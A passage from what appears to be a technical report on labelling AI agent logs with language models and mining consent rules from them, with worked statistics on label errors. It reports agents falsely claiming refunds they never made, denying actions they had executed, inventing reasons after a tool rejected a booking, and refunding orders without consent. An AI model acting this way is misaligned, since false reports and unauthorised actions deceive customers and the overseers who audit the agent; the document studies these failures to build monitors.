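MENTOR, the system that Anand and colleagues built to check tool calls against a written manual, takes its alphabet from a formal specification. Its labeler handles only the prose in a run. Before the agent's first call, the labeler turns the task description into one or more artificial tool calls, using names, arguments and extraction instructions from the specification. A request to fly from Toronto to Chicago in business class becomes `request_travel(Toronto, Chicago, class=business, urgent=false)`. After each call that returns free text, the labeler chooses one label from a short list for that tool, or none. For example, it can label a reply from the distance tool as "500 km or more". Ordinary code handles the rest, including comparing arguments and evaluating the temporal formulas.

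Anand and colleagues try different language models as the labeler and measure how often an agent follows the manual, not how many labels are correct. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all three runs. The agents, based on the models Qwen3 and Gemma 4, worked in a retail domain and in one called Sneaky Sasquatch, where some tasks involve giving patients suitable food.

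| Labeler | Sasquatch, Qwen3 | Sasquatch, Gemma 4 | Retail, Qwen3 | Retail, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 79 | 35 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70 | 62 | 39 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned for labelling | 68 | 60 | 44 | 28 |
| Five open-weight models without fine-tuning | 2–7 | 5–9 | 35–44 | 25–28 |

In the Sasquatch domain, using MENTOR with a weak labeler was worse than not using MENTOR. Without it, the Qwen3 agent succeeded in all five runs on at least 33 per cent of the tasks, and succeeding in five out of five runs is harder than succeeding in three out of three. Wrong labels probably caused MENTOR to block correct calls or require steps that the agent had already taken. In retail, the labeler made little difference, and the small model Llama 3.1 did as well as any other. Compliance is therefore a poor proxy for label accuracy, because many tasks may not depend on the labels.

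The training data for the fine-tuned model suggest more directly that wording alone can move an event from one symbol to another. The researchers took 160 labelled examples, had another model rephrase each one three times, and asked GPT-4.1 to label the results. They kept the 441 rephrased examples whose label hadn't changed, so GPT-4.1 gave a different label to the other 39, or 8 per cent. Some of those 39 may have changed the meaning as well as the wording. Discarding them left the fine-tuned model with fewer borderline examples to train on.

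Labelling with GPT-4.1 cost between 0.30 and 1.24 US cents per task, and GPT-4.1 mini cost about a fifth of that. The fine-tuned model has no fee per task, but someone has to run it. Anand and colleagues state that MENTOR doesn't suit settings where the agent has to interact with people, so their results don't cover the refund agent's main difficulty, recognizing consent in a conversation.

### Codebook entries

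A labeler needs more than a symbol's name. YES could stand for the word "yes", agreement to anything, or agreement to a refund, and a codebook states which is meant. In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on finding passages in news that may bias a reader, the codebook entry for each bias contains a definition, typical signals, a positive example, a negative example, and a note on how it differs from similar biases.

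The negative example for hindsight bias is a near miss. It looks back on a failed policy and concludes that the critics were right, but it also records that analysts had disagreed at the time, so it doesn't present the failure as obvious. Near misses are more useful than unrelated text, because they show the labeler where the category ends. An entry for YES in the same style could look like this:

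| Part | Entry for YES |
|---|---|
| Definition | The customer accepts the refund that the agent proposed in its latest question, on the terms stated there. |
| Text to read | The agent's latest question and the customer's reply. |
| Order number | Every order for which the question proposed a refund, and no other. |
| Positive examples | "yes please" or "do it" after "refund $40?" |
| Negative examples | "yes" after "did the parcel arrive damaged?"; "yes, I've read your refund policy" after "refund $40?" |
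| Boundaries | If the customer accepts a refund on different terms, use COUNTER. If the reply leaves open whether the customer accepts, use UNCLEAR. Ignore the customer's tone. |

In run 4, this entry gives the customer's "yes" the symbol YES for order 40 only, so the per-order rule detects the unauthorised refund of order 41. The next table applies the entry to three other replies to "refund $40?".

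| Reply | Symbol | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "go ahead" | YES | The customer accepts without conditions. |
| "yes, but only half" | COUNTER | The customer accepts a refund, but not one of $40. |
| "fine, whatever" | YES | The customer accepts, and the entry ignores tone. |

The shop has to decide how to handle the second reply. If COUNTER is a separate symbol, the rule "no REFUND until YES" correctly flags an agent that pays $40, but it also flags one that immediately pays the $20 the customer asked for. The shop could require the agent to confirm the new amount first, which would produce an ordinary YES. Or it could attach the accepted amount to the symbol and compare it with the amount in its payment records.

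The label for "Fine, whatever" also depends on policy, since a shop that wants explicit consent could label it UNCLEAR. If the agent had asked "refund or replacement?", the reply would be UNCLEAR even under the present entry, because it doesn't choose between them.

A separate UNCLEAR symbol lets an engineer see how much a rule depends on doubtful cases. Suppose that of 100 refunds, 90 follow a clear acceptance, 6 follow an unclear reply and 4 follow a refusal. The consent rule then has a confidence of 0.90 if unclear replies don't count as consent and 0.96 if they do.

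### One label or several, and events that fit none

A reply like "no, send a replacement" needs more than one label because it contains both an answer and a new request. In MENTOR, several propositions can be true of one event because code derives them from the label and the call's arguments. Customer messages can be handled similarly if the labeler fills two slots, one for the answer (YES, NO, COUNTER, UNCLEAR or nothing) and one for any new request. The labeler can then record both parts of the message but can't mark the same answer as both YES and NO.

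Giving an event several labels adds candidate rules. It also puts more than one symbol at the same position, so the rule templates need the stricter formulas used for batches of calls. One label is enough where events rarely do two things at once, as with most tool outputs.

Every list also needs a symbol for events that fit no entry. If a customer asks about opening hours and the list contains only YES and NO, the labeler has to record an answer the customer never gave. There can be many such events. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used text patterns to sort the closing messages of 1,730 failed customer-service runs into claims of success and admissions of failure. The messages from 361 runs (21 per cent) matched both kinds of pattern or neither, and Advani kept these as a separate, ambiguous group.

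OTHER and UNCLEAR should remain separate symbols, because an unclear reply might be consent, whereas a question about opening hours clearly is not. The miner can leave OTHER out of its rules, since the events under it have nothing in common, but those events should stay in the trace if any rule concerns which event comes immediately next.

### How much the labeler should see

The labeler needs at least the agent's question to interpret a "yes". *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) generated correct runs of a simulated refund desk and made faulty copies of them, for example by removing the check that a customer is eligible for a refund. For four of the six types of fault, the agent's final reply stayed the same, so a labeler that saw only that reply could not detect the fault.

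A language model that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of the runs with these four faults, depending on the type. It flagged the correct originals just as often, because their requests and replies were identical. When the same model read every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

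The model's flags depended on its instructions as well as the text it saw. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and correct runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points. When the model checked each step instead, it often overlooked the reply. Some faulty runs contained one of four invented promises to the customer. The model always flagged one of these promises but flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs. A labeler should therefore get a specific question about each kind of event, such as "does this message promise a payment?"

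An engineer can also test a codebook with pairs like Mohammadi's. They can write two events that differ only in the detail that matters, such as "yes" after "refund $40?" and "yes" after "did the parcel arrive damaged?", and check that the labels differ.

Giving the model more context than it needs can distort its labels. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments on this. In one, which tested 12 models, positive or negative earlier turns in a conversation shifted a model's judgement of an unchanged item, most of all when the model was uncertain about it. In another, the model gave documents lower relevance scores if it had just judged highly relevant ones. So a model might label "Fine, whatever" as YES in a friendly conversation and NO in a hostile one, or label it differently depending on the other events in the batch. Sending each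 event in a separate request, with only the few earlier messages named in the codebook, avoids most of this.

### Which model, and which version of it

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues argue that discovery needs a powerful model and that smaller ones can handle assignment. The results for MENTOR partly support this. A model with four billion parameters was usable after fine-tuning, but larger models without fine-tuning failed in one domain. In Mohammadi's test, a model with eight billion parameters flagged all 100 correct runs, so its warnings were uninformative. The better model had 14 billion parameters but came from a different developer, so size may not explain the whole difference. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time, and taking the majority of three answers from the better model didn't improve on a single answer.

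The labeler should preferably be a different model from the one that drives the agent. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four language models as assistants in a simulated bank. In one setup, a second copy of the same model reviewed every action before it took effect, which reduced the share of cases with a violation from 9.6 to 6.4 per cent. But on the rule that customers may withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, the assistants handled 66.7 per cent of cases correctly with or without the reviewer. Huyut considers it plausible that both copies miscounted the days in the same way. If a labeler shares the agent's misreadings, a violation can look like compliance in the mined rules. ATLAS used DeepSeek V4 Flash as both agent and labeler. For labeling events that depend on dates, a few lines of code are a better choice than a language model.

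Updating the program that runs a model can change the labels even when the model's name and the prompt stay the same. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test on a newer version of the program, the flag rates fell from 34 to 76 per cent to 20 to 26 per cent. If a log is labelled partly before and partly after such an update, a rule's confidence could drop even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

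An engineer can guard against this by storing the labels with the model, software version, settings, prompt and codebook used to produce them. Hosted models make this harder. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, records the name of every model requested but notes that changes on the provider's side may go unobserved. Relabelling a fixed set of events at regular intervals can reveal such changes. If the labels in this set change, the engineer should relabel the whole log before mining it, because a mixture of old and new labels is hard to interpret.

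### Labels that depend on later events

The abstraction function α in this report may consult earlier events of a run but not later ones. The assignment step in ATLAS breaks this restriction, because the model receives the complete run. It computes

α(eᵢ | e₁, …, eₙ) where a live monitor can only compute α(eᵢ | e₁, …, eᵢ).

The difference matters most for ambiguous events. Suppose a log contains 100 refunds, of which 80 follow a clear acceptance and 20 follow a reply such as "hm, OK then". A labeler that reads only up to the reply might label those 20 replies UNCLEAR, which gives "no REFUND until YES" a confidence of 0.80. A labeler that also sees the refund may infer that the customer agreed. If it labels 18 of the 20 replies YES, confidence rises to 0.98. The miner then reports that the agent issues refunds only after consent, although the agent also issues them after unclear replies. Similarly,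 if the same words come before a replacement, the labeler may record NO, which creates evidence for "no REPLACE until NO".

A monitor that enforces the mined rule has to label the reply before it allows the refund. It would get the label UNCLEAR for all 20 ambiguous replies and raise an alarm on a fifth of refunds, although the rule seemed to have almost no exceptions.

The ATLAS symbol `EXPLOITABLE_FILE` could have the same problem. A labeler may more readily call a file exploitable if the agent went on to exploit it than if the agent ignored it. The rule "No success until something exploitable appears" would then hold partly because of the labeling. When ATLAS guides an agent live, it labels one command and its output at a time, so it has less information than the labeler that produced the learned model. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues don't report how often the two methods agree.

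It is uncertain how strongly hindsight bias affects current models. Jhang gave several of them 90 everyday situations and asked how likely an outcome was, either before or after revealing that it had happened. When told to set the known outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower estimates on average than they had without knowing it, the opposite of hindsight bias. Leaving out the instruction raised the estimates by 3.9 percentage points for Sonnet and by 0.9 for one setting of Flash. These effects are small, but estimating a probability is a different task from labelling an ambiguous message. Jhang also cites a study of clinical timelines in which models' judgements shifted with the outcome.

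Telling the labeler to ignore later events is unreliable. In Jhang's test, the instruction may have led some models to overcorrect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a related test of models that see an earlier score before giving their own. An explicit warning and step-by-step reasoning were tried in only one case, and neither reduced the earlier score's influence. Withholding the later events is safer, and it is easy because the log is already in order.

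Withholding later events from the labeler takes more requests, because each event needs its own. Labelling a run of 20 events in one pass means reading 20 events. If each request contains an event and everything before it, the labeler reads 20 · 21 / 2 = 210 events in total. If each request contains only the event and the one before it, the total is about 40.

An engineer who already has labels from complete runs can test them for hindsight by cutting off a sample of runs right after the labelled event and labelling that event again. The old labels contain hindsight if many labels change and the old ones mostly fit what happened next better than the new ones do.

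Some labels depend on what the agent does later, such as whether the message "you'll get your money today" is a false promise. The labeler should record only what is known at the time, using the symbol PROMISE. A response rule can then require every PROMISE to be followed later by REFUND, and the miner counts how often the rule holds.

### Labels taken from the agent's own account

An agent's messages and notes often describe what it has done, but they can be wrong. If the labeler assigns symbols based on these descriptions, the mined rules describe the agent's claims rather than its actions. Among the failed runs that Advani studied, 36 per cent ended with the agent claiming an action it had not taken. In one, an airline agent told a customer that it had processed a refund of $686, but the database showed no refund. A labeler that assigns REFUND to this message adds a false event to the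 trace.

The rate of false claims depends on whether someone else can check them. They made up 45 per cent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 per cent in retail, but only 3 per cent in telecom, where the simulated customer could see the state of the device. Language models that read whole runs rated a run 0.27 to 0.36 points more "completed", apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, if it contained confident phrases such as "successfully", regardless of what had happened. Removing the agent's text didn't solve the problem. Across five models and several prompts, including one that left only the customer's requests and the tools' outputs, no combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false claims from real successes. However, a miner only needs to know whether a call, such as a refund, returned without an error, which is easier to decide than whether a whole task succeeded.

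Agents also deny things they have done. In 26 per cent of the violations in Huyut's simulated bank, the agent told the customer that it had not taken the action it had just executed. Someone who reads only the conversation would record these as correct refusals. The violations were identified from the record of tool calls, but the 26 per cent figure comes from an exploratory analysis by two language models with a human check.

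Fixed rules should therefore derive the symbols for tool calls from the calls and their returns, and the labeler should handle only prose. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a simple example. An agent that had to email the staff handbook to a new employee wrote that the handbook was attached, but the tool call contained no attachment. A language model detected the mismatch by comparing the email's text with the call.

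A claim can have its own symbol. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) does something similar for agents that have to review a set of files. Its judge receives only the agent's report and a record of which files the agent opened. If the agent left files unread, the judge decides whether the report falsely claims a full reading, admits the gap or fails to mention it. In the shop's log, a message such as "I've refunded your order" could become CLAIM_REFUND, while REFUND would stand only for a successful payment. The rule "no CLAIM_REFUND until REFUND" would then catch the airline agent's error. Adding DENY_REFUND would allow the rule "no DENY_REFUND after REFUND", which would catch the bank agent's error.

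The same care applies to reasons an agent gives in a tool's arguments. In Anand and colleagues' travel tasks, business class on a short flight requires an urgent need, and agents without MENTOR often invented one after the booking tool rejected their attempt. MENTOR's labeler takes the urgency from the customer's original request, so an invented reason doesn't change the label.

Run 4 of the refund log combines both dangers. Suppose that after the customer's "yes", the agent had written in its notes that the customer agreed to refunds for orders 40 and 41. A labeler that reads the whole run would see this note and two matching refunds, and could easily assign YES to both orders. A labeler that reads only the agent's question and the customer's reply would see only order 40 mentioned.

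## Measuring label errors before mining

In a trace, a labeler's mistakes look the same as an agent's exceptions to a rule. If no YES comes before a refund, either the agent paid without consent or the labeler missed the consent. So before mining, an engineer needs people to label some of the same events to find out how often the labeler is wrong and on which symbols.

### A sample with enough rare events

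A random sample contains mostly common events. For *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person and a language model each labelled the same 56 steps for ten kinds of behaviour. Neither labelled any step as learning, so the sample couldn't show whether the model would recognize learning when it occurred.

It is better to sample a set number of events from each symbol the labeler assigned, such as 100, or all of them if there are fewer. This guarantees enough events labeled NO, but it may not include enough refusals that the labeler missed. Because the labeler gave those refusals other symbols, the sample should also include extra events from places where a refusal is likely, such as replies directly after a question about a refund.

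Two people then label the sample independently, using the codebook and the same text the labeler read, but without seeing its labels. Researchers who only need good labels often skip this last precaution. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for failed runs of coding agents, and two annotators then reviewed the draft. The annotators' high agreement may come partly from starting with the same draft.

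### Agreement between two people

If two people each mark 2 of 100 messages as refusals but choose different ones, they still agree on 96 messages. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of events on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned symbols at random with their usual frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For the two people above, it is slightly negative.

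The next table gives invented labels for 100 replies to the question "refund $40?".

| | B: YES | B: NO | B: UNCLEAR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: YES | 44 | 0 | 6 | 50 |
| A: NO | 0 | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| A: UNCLEAR | 6 | 3 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

A and B agree on 44 + 27 + 11 = 82 replies, so p_o is 0.82. By chance they would agree on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 of them, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.38) / 0.62 = 0.71. Kappa can also be computed for one symbol at a time by treating all the others as "not this symbol". It is 0.86 for NO, 0.76 for YES and only 0.44 for UNCLEAR. A and B never confuse YES with NO, but they disagree about when a reply counts as UNCLEAR, so that part of the codebook needs work. Kappa also depends on how common each symbol is, so a value from a sample enriched with rare symbols cannot be compared with one from a random sample.

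After measuring agreement, the two people discuss their differences and settle on a final label for each event. Some events have no single right label. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people sorted each of 77 agent actions by type. All three agreed on 54, two agreed on 19, and each chose a different type for 4. The dataset excludes actions with several defensible labels. The log used for mining will still contain such events, so it makes more sense to keep them in the sample and label them UNCLEAR.

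### Published agreement on agent runs

Much of the published evidence is about why whole runs fail. Expert annotators for MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, reached a kappa of 0.88 after repeated rounds of agreement studies. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), people and language models graded 117 complete runs on qualities such as how well the agent followed its plan. On part of the data, kappa between the models and the people ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 for three of these qualities. Agreement was much lower in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), where four experts judged whether cooperating agents had grounded their statements or asserted things without checking. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was 0.398.

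These results don't show that annotators would agree on single actions. Two people can agree that a run failed for lack of verification and still disagree about which steps were checks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested models that assigned error labels after reading entire debates between agents. The models sometimes recognized broad categories but struggled with labels that required linking a failure to a specific turn.

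A few studies measured agreement on single steps. The closest to event symbols is *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.5 assigned one of ten symbols to each shell command and, in a separate benchmark, one of five to each turn. The study compared more than 15,000 of these labels with human ones. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labelled passages from agents' thoughts and actions at three levels of detail. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people judged 2,264 actions of agents that operate a computer.

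| Source | Labels | Annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 10 purposes of a shell command | GPT-5.5 and a person | 0.76–0.97 |
| Fan and colleagues | 5 phases of a software repair | GPT-5.5 and a person | 0.88–0.98 |
| *When Actions Go Off-Task* | on task, or one of 3 ways to be off task | three people | 0.84 |
| Gao and colleagues | 10 actions | two people | 0.81 |
| Gao and colleagues | 46 sub-actions | two people | 0.44 |
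| Gao and colleagues | 120 detailed categories | two people | 0.27 |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | grounding, retrieval, reasoning and planning, each present or absent | GPT-OSS-120B and a person | 0.11–0.43 |

Agreement seems to depend mainly on how much interpretation the labels require. Many of Fan and colleagues' symbols follow from the command's name (`cat` for inspecting a file, `pip` for setting up the environment), so a parser could probably assign them. Only one person labelled each event, so we can't tell from the study how well people agree on these symbols.

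Gao and colleagues' results suggest that an engineer should test a codebook on real logs. Two coders reached a kappa of 0.72 for sub-actions on 20 sentences from research papers, but 0.44 on 90 passages from agent runs. None of these studies measured agreement on consent, so the shop has to measure that itself.

Models can agree with each other on labels and still disagree with people, so agreement between models can't replace a check against human labels. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that puts the same codebook questions to a model and a person for each step of a run. Two models agreed on 91 per cent of labels (kappa 0.82). On Gao and colleagues' most detailed categories, three models had a joint kappa of 0.65 with each other, while each model's kappa with a person was between 0.27 and 0.33. The samples were different, and the one labelled by a person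 had only 36 passages, but the gap is large.

### Precision and recall for each symbol

Once people have settled on final labels, the engineer can compare the labeler's output with them. Precision is the share of events the labeler gave a symbol for which that symbol is correct. Recall is the share of events that should have the symbol and received it. The engineer should compute both for each symbol, because overall accuracy mostly reflects the common symbols.

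Suppose a log contains 10,000 customer messages. The table gives the final human labels for an invented sample of 100 messages from each of the labeler's symbols.

| Labeler's symbol | Messages in the log | People: YES | People: NO | People: OTHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 2,000 | 96 | 1 | 3 |
| NO | 100 | 2 | 90 | 8 |
| OTHER | 7,900 | 1 | 1 | 98 |

Each row gives the precision directly, 96 per cent for YES and 90 per cent for NO. Recall requires scaling the rows up to the size of the log, because each sampled YES stands for 20 messages and each sampled OTHER for 79. The log therefore contains an estimated 90 + 20 + 79 = 189 refusals. The labeler labeled 90 of them NO, so its recall for NO is 48 per cent. Without scaling, recall would appear to be 90 of 92, or 98 per cent.

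This estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on a single message in the bottom row. One refusal in 100 messages is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03 to 5.4 per cent, or between 2 and 430 refusals among the OTHER messages, so recall could be anywhere from about 17 to 80 per cent. Labelling more OTHER messages at random would narrow the range slowly, but if only 200 of them directly follow a question about a refund, a person can read all 200.

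### Rerunning the labeler

The same labeler may assign different symbols to the same actions on another day. To measure this, an engineer can relabel the sample with the same model and prompt, then with a reworded prompt, then with another model, and count the changes for each symbol. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that hardware, numerical precision and the way a provider batches requests can change a model's output for the same prompt even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness.

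Rewording the prompt can matter more. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that prompts with the same meaning could lead to quite different labels, especially in tasks that required interpretation. Taking the majority label across prompts only partly solved the problem.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had models label each text with 64 different prompts and measured disagreement between the labels with the Gini impurity. For two labels, this is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of prompts that gave one of them. If 48 of the 64 prompts label a reply YES, q is 0.75 and the impurity is 0.375, while an even split gives the maximum of 0.5. Labels often varied more on texts that human coders also disagreed on, although this differed between models. Replies with high impurity are therefore good candidates for human review.

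Relabelling the same text with a different model tests whether the labels depend on the choice of model. In *MAESTRO* (2026), different models sometimes gave different causes for the same failure, although all had the same answer and definitions. Totals can hide such differences. Gao and colleagues' three models ranked the ten actions by frequency in almost the same order (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.99), even though they often disagreed about individual passages. Similar rankings are enough to describe an agent's overall behaviour, but specification mining needs the correct symbol at each position.

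Stable labels can still be wrong. A labeler that always labels "go ahead" as OTHER would pass every rerun test, so these tests can't replace the comparison with human labels.

### How label errors reach rules

In *The effect of noise on mined declarative constraints*, Di Ciccio, Mecella and Mendling (2015) tested how robust process-mining rule templates are to errors in a log. More noise lowered the support of many rules, but only moderately for most templates. Averages over templates are a poor guide to a particular rule, but an engineer can calculate the effect on the consent rule, "no REFUND until YES", from the labeler's error rates. The figures below are illustrative and assume that label errors are independent.

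Suppose that each of 200 refunds follows exactly one real consent. The labeler detects each consent with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and never labels anything else YES. The agent always obeys the rule that consent must come before a refund, but the rule's expected confidence in the labeled data is only 0.95. The probability that the rule holds for all 200 refunds in that data is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A miner that reports only rules without exceptions would almost certainly miss it.

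False consents have the opposite effect. Suppose the labeler wrongly assigns YES to 3 per cent of messages that don't give consent, and the agent pays a refund after m such messages without any real consent. The refund passes as compliant if at least one of the m messages is labeled YES, which has probability 1 − 0.97ᵐ.

| Other messages before the refund | Chance that the violation passes as compliant |
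|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 50 | 78% |

With an error rate of 3 per cent, the labeler still produces many false YES labels in long conversations, and its precision is poor. If each of the 200 refunds follows one consent and 20 other messages, the labeler produces 190 correct YES labels and 120 false ones, a precision of 61 per cent.

With both kinds of error, a refund counts as a violation only if no message has a false YES and the real consent is either absent or missed. Let r be the recall for YES, f the share of other messages wrongly labelled YES, and v the share of refunds that the agent pays without consent. The expected confidence is

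1 − (1 − f)ᵐ · [v + (1 − v)(1 − r)].

With r = 0.95, f = 0.03 and m = 20, an agent that always obtains consent gets a confidence of 0.97. An agent that skips consent for every tenth refund gets 0.92, which is higher than its true rate of 0.90.

The effect of an error depends on whether the symbol is the rule's trigger or its witness:

| Label error | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|
| Missed witness | Correct behaviour looks like a violation, so confidence is too low. |
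| False witness | A violation looks like correct behaviour, so confidence is too high. |
| Missed trigger | The rule goes untested at that point, so support falls and a violation may pass. |
| False trigger | The rule applies where it shouldn't, so support rises and there may be false alarms. |

In the consent rule, the trigger REFUND comes from a tool call, so most label errors affect the witness, YES. High recall for YES keeps the confidence of a true rule high, and a low rate of false YES labels keeps violations detectable. A prohibition such as "no REFUND after NO" has no witness, so violations go undetected when the labeler misses a refusal. If each run contains at most one refusal, a recall of 48 per cent for NO would hide about half of the violations.

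The most harmful mistake is to label a refusal as YES. The false label satisfies the consent rule and doesn't trigger the prohibition, so a refund after that refusal breaks neither rule. In the invented sample, 1 of the 100 messages labelled YES was a refusal, which suggests about 20 such cases in the log.

A similar asymmetry appears in access control, where software decides who may open which file. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, analyse a safeguard that must refuse every request on a fixed list but receives only a description of each request, which may be inaccurate. Only errors that make a forbidden request look allowed can lead to unsafe access. The opposite error causes the safeguard to refuse a legitimate request, which is a nuisance but not a security risk.

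### Setting a confidence threshold

Work on mining rules from program traces has long accepted rules with some exceptions. *Perracotta*, by Yang, Evans and colleagues, mined rules from imperfect traces of large programs. It split each trace into parts and required a minimum share of the parts to satisfy a pattern, according to Xia's *Presentation of Perracotta* (2006). An engineer who knows the label error rate can derive this minimum instead of guessing it.

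If the labeler produces no false YES labels, a consent rule that the agent never breaks has an expected confidence of r. The threshold therefore has to be below r. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati prove a similar result for rules mined from access records in which a share ε of the labels is wrong at random. If a correct rule applies to n records and the threshold θ is above 1 − ε, the probability that the rule reaches the threshold is at most

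exp(−2n(θ − (1 − ε))²).

With 15 per cent of labels wrong and a threshold of 0.90, the exact probability that a correct rule passes is 19 per cent with 36 records, 2.5 per cent with 200 and 0.0002 per cent with 1,000. Collecting more data therefore makes a correct rule less likely to pass, and the correct rules that do pass are mostly those with the least evidence.

A reasonable threshold allows for chance variation by going two standard errors below the expected value:

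r − 2√(r(1 − r)/n).

For a recall of 0.95, this gives a threshold of 0.92 with 200 refunds and 0.85 with 20. The recall is also an estimate. If the labeler found 95 of 100 consents in a simple random sample of consents, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 0.89. That would lower the threshold for 200 refunds to about 0.85.

A threshold that low also admits rules that the agent sometimes breaks. If the agent skips consent for every tenth refund, the rule's expected confidence is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The threshold can only select rules for review, and someone has to read the exceptions to find out which are real. With 200 refunds and a confidence of 0.95, there are only ten exceptions to read. Reading them doesn't reveal false consents, so the reviewer should also sample the refunds that passed and check the messages labelled YES.

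It is also possible to correct the confidence for known label errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which was developed for imperfect medical tests. Let a be the probability that a compliant refund passes the rule, b the probability that a violation passes, and C the observed confidence. The estimated share of refunds that really comply is

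(C − b) / (a − b).

In the example with both kinds of error, a is 0.97 and b is 0.46, so an observed confidence of 0.92 corresponds to a true rate of about 0.90. Because a − b is about 0.5, any error in C nearly doubles in the estimated true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to estimate the labeler's error rates from a human-labeled sample and add a confidence interval.

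The correction can make estimates worse if the error rates come from a different kind of data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one set of error rates for several models can reverse a comparison between them, especially when the correction's denominator is small. A team that replaces its agent's model should therefore measure the labeler's error rates again on the new agent's runs.

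A threshold for single rules is a poor guide to how often a monitor will raise an alarm. If ten rules each hold in 95 per cent of runs and their exceptions are independent, all ten hold in only about 60 per cent of runs. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) found the same problem in real event logs, where sets of mined rules often had a lower overall confidence than the threshold each rule had met.

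### Errors that repeat

Labelers often make the same mistake on the same wording, so their errors aren't independent. Suppose the labeler misses "go ahead" every time and recognizes every other consent. If 5 per cent of customers use the phrase, the labeler's recall is 0.95, as before. But if the shop adds "Go ahead" as a suggested reply in its app and 80 per cent of customers tap it, the consent rule's confidence falls to 0.20, and a threshold based on a recall of 0.95 would reject the rule. In a log where nobody uses the phrase, confidence is 1, and the same threshold is lower than it needs to be.

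Repeated false consents also change the number of missed violations. Suppose again that 20 other messages precede each refund without consent, and that the labeler marks 3 per cent of these messages YES. This gives an average of 0.6 false labels per refund, but their effect depends on how they are spread across refunds.

| Spread of the false YES labels | Violations that pass as compliant |
|---|---|
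| All in a few runs, on every message | 3% |
| Independent | 46% |
| At most one per run | 60% |

The last case could arise if a complaint form inserted "yes, I've read your refund policy" into 60 per cent of runs and the labeler always labeled it as consent. The measured error rate is 3 per cent in all three cases, so the engineer can't tell from that rate alone how many violations the miner will miss.

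Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested how repeated errors affect their threshold result. They corrupted 15 per cent of the labels in an access-control dataset and counted how many of 400 correct rules still reached a confidence of 0.90. With independent errors, 7 per cent did. This rose to 30 per cent when errors came in blocks, and the average confidence varied more than six times as much between repetitions. In the most extreme setting, 73 per cent of the correct rules reached the threshold, so the limit of 1 − ε no longer applied.

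Evidence from outside agent logs suggests that repeated errors are common. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) checked statistical conclusions based on language-model labels in 37 annotation tasks. Between 31 and 50 per cent of the conclusions were wrong, depending on the size of the model. A model's labelling accuracy was a poor guide to whether the conclusions were right, and the paper suggests that systematic errors may be one reason.

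To find repeated errors, an engineer can group the labeler's mistakes in the sample by wording, the customer's channel and the agent's preceding question. If five missed consents all read "go ahead", the codebook needs a change, whereas five unrelated misses are closer to random noise.

The engineer can also measure missed violations directly, without assuming independence. Real violations may be too rare for this, but the engineer can easily make artificial ones by deleting the customer's consent from runs that contain it, much as Mohammadi removed steps from correct runs. The labeler then labels the remaining messages. If "no REFUND until YES" still holds in 30 of 100 edited runs, the labeler's false YES labels would hide roughly 30 per cent of similar violations.

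## Mining rules, reading them back and refining the symbols

An engineer can start mining once they know which label errors to expect. The first set of symbols rarely yields the rules they need, so they work in rounds, mining rules, looking up the logged events behind each one and revising the symbols before mining again. The revisions needed depend partly on the miner, because different kinds of miner fail in different ways on the same symbols.

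### Template miners

With the seven meaning-based symbols, a template miner tests 3 × 42 = 126 instances of the precedence, response and prohibition templates. Of these, 47 hold without exception in the running log: 17 precedence rules, 5 response rules and 25 prohibitions. Six of the prohibitions forbid a REQUEST after some other symbol. They are trivial, because REQUEST stands for the opening message and so always comes first.

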